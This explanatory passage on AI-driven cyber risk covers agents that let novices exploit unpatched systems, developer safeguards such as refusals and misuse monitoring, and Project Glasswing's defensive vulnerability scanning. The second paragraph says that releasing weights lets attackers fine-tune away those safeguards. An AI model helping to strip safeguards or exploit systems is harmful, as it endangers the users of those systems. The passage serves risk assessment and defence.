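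Cheap agents also change who can attack. Unskilled attackers used to need malicious code written by better programmers, even to exploit known flaws. Sperisen and colleagues point out that an agent can now write and run this code on request. They think it is reasonable to assume that complete novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

Safeguards can reduce the risk without reducing the capability. OpenAI assesses them in a separate report, where it can argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A developer loses most of its control over all three once people can download the model, so a weaker open model may pose more risk than a stronger one with good safeguards. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its framework suggests that testers try training the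 model further, since attackers could do the same.

AI also helps defenders, which tests of attacking skill don't measure. Anthropic (2026) reports that partners in its Project Glasswing used its models to find many vulnerabilities, but that this has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company now offers free, regular scans to open-source projects. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the update. An organisation that takes months to patch its servers may therefore be at greater risk from a cheap, mediocre model than a careful organisation is from a model that is much better at hacking.
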